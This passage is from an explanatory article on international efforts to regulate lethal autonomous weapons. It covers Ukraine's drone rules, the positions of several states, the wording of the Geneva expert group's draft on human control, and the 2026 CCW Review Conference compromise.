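Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ministry has working rules for particular drones but no general doctrine. The verification requirement may have been written mainly for drones that shoot down other aircraft, since it refers to "interception".

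It isn't clear how the "Terminator" test near Bakhmut fits with these rules. The ministry may have introduced them after the test or granted an exception, or the testers may have ignored them. Drones such as the Bumblebee, which can attack without a pilot, comply only if their crews don't use that ability.

Many people doubt that a country fighting for its survival should have to accept limits before its enemy does. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Ukraine also has practical reasons not to accept limits alone. Russia probably already uses its V2U drone without an operator, Russian jamming often cuts the link operators need to control their drones, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. A limit that only Ukraine obeyed could lead to more Ukrainian deaths without protecting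 anyone from Russian drones. For much the same reason, Ukraine moved in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined.

This argument doesn't work against the existing laws of war, which bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. Ukraine has also accepted Additional Protocol I. It is a reasonable argument against new limits that only one side accepts, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Ukraine would still have reason for restraint, because many of its civilians live near the front, and a drone that attacks anyone it finds in an area could kill them. States could also write a treaty that takes effect only after certain countries join, but if Russia were one of them, it could delay the treaty indefinitely by staying out.

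### Where do Turkey, Russia, Israel and China stand?

Turkey, which makes and exports armed drones, accepted the expert group's report in September 2026 with many reservations. Its delegate said that sentences using "must" only restate obligations each state already has, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey didn't accept that these rules bind countries that are not party to Additional Protocol I as customary law. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, and said that nothing in the report should require companies to share source code or training data.

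Russia says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate argued that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia also called human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of control, which would leave no shared standard for a state to break.

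Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and it tried to make the expert group's safeguards optional. One draft would have required a human to make or authorise any change to a weapon's mission parameters. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the laws of war, because it thought lawful updates might happen during an operation without human involvement.

China has been more open to new rules, but only for a narrow group of weapons. In 2022 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that had five characteristics at once, including being impossible to stop and learning in ways that exceeded human expectations. The ban would not cover the Harpy, which doesn't learn. In September 2026 China welcomed the expert group's report and called for a new mandate that every state could accept.

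### What the Geneva text says about human control

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. It would also prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). This is the most demanding sentence in the draft, because it would rule out launching a weapon in the hope that it works as intended.

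The draft listed ways for states to provide judgement and control. They should put each weapon under a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations. They should limit what kinds of target the weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times, and restrict it to military objects within a defined perimeter. They should also make sure they can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall would still meet this last requirement if it had a self-destruct timer, regardless of how many people it might hit before the timer ran out.

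In September 2026 the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest that a person had to keep controlling the weapon after launch. Pakistan preferred the old order because "control" alone might suggest that a machine could control itself. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to link the word "human" to both nouns. The Chair's later summary of the adopted report used the new order.

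The Chair also deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. According to a United Nations transcript, some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while the weaker "should" risked diluting states' existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text also lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States.

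Human Rights Watch also says the final text covers only the laws of war, while earlier drafts covered all international law. The Chair described the final text a little more broadly, as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict". When the United States suggested similar wording, Norway thought it would still include human rights law where it applies in war. So the text may have been narrowed less than Human Rights Watch fears, though states will probably argue about it.

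The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't pose a serious risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it is carrying soldiers but may be full of commuters by the time a drone finds it, whereas a tank's function doesn't change in this way.

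### Which drones would the text cover?

The table applies the December draft's wording to drones described earlier, using the Chair's explanation that the definition depends on what a weapon can do. The ordinary laws of war apply to all of these drones, whether or not they meet the definition.

| Drone | Is it an autonomous weapon? | What would the draft mean for it? |
|---|---|---|
| TB2 | No, because the crew selects the target | Permitted |
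| Harop with an operator | Unclear, because it may be able to attack unaided | Permitted, but with limits if it has that ability |
| Harpy in autonomous mode | Yes | Restricted in area, time and targets; easier to justify at sea than over a town |
| FPV drone that follows only what its pilot marks | No, even after the link fails | Permitted |
| FPV drone that can also pick a target | Yes, even if its pilot always chooses | Restricted |
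| Drones sent to find targets in an area | Yes, unless people have already picked out a specific group, such as one convoy | Restricted, or unclear if the convoy mixes with other traffic |
| Molniya with target templates | Yes, if investigators are right about its software | Prohibited from attacking a civilian petrol station |
| V2U with no modem | Probably | Restricted, and probably prohibited near civilians |
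| "Terminator" quadcopters | Yes | Probably prohibited if they attack anything they find |

Under the capability test, two FPV drones that look the same and cost about the same could be classified differently, and a software update could change a drone's classification. The test at least prevents a state from avoiding the limits by promising never to switch on an autonomous mode.

The December draft also included a request that states reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons, so it would not cover strikes that a pilot approves, even if the pilot has only six seconds to approve each of ten strikes.

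### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with the expert group's text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In September Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting them.

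Either figure suggests that the campaigners would have won a majority vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to Stanciuc, Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent of binding measures. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted them. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

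Negotiators announced a compromise on 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. A Brazilian diplomat said that supporters of a treaty had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it "regrets" that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate they did agree on "watered-down" and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

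Switzerland's Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of discussion. He and the Swiss foreign ministry pointed out that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni said in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that the states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument.

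Thöni has a point, because the previous mandate called only for "a set of elements of an instrument", whereas the new one calls for the instrument itself. But both mandates left open whether the instrument would be binding, the question governments disagree about most. Russia and the United States can block a treaty in 2028, as they did in 2026.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after talks there disappointed them. There might be enough support, since the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), in December 2025 by 164 votes to six with seven abstentions. Russia has called discussions in other forums counterproductive. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the countries that make many of these drones, but it could make autonomous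 weapons harder for them to sell abroad and could influence what other armies consider acceptable.
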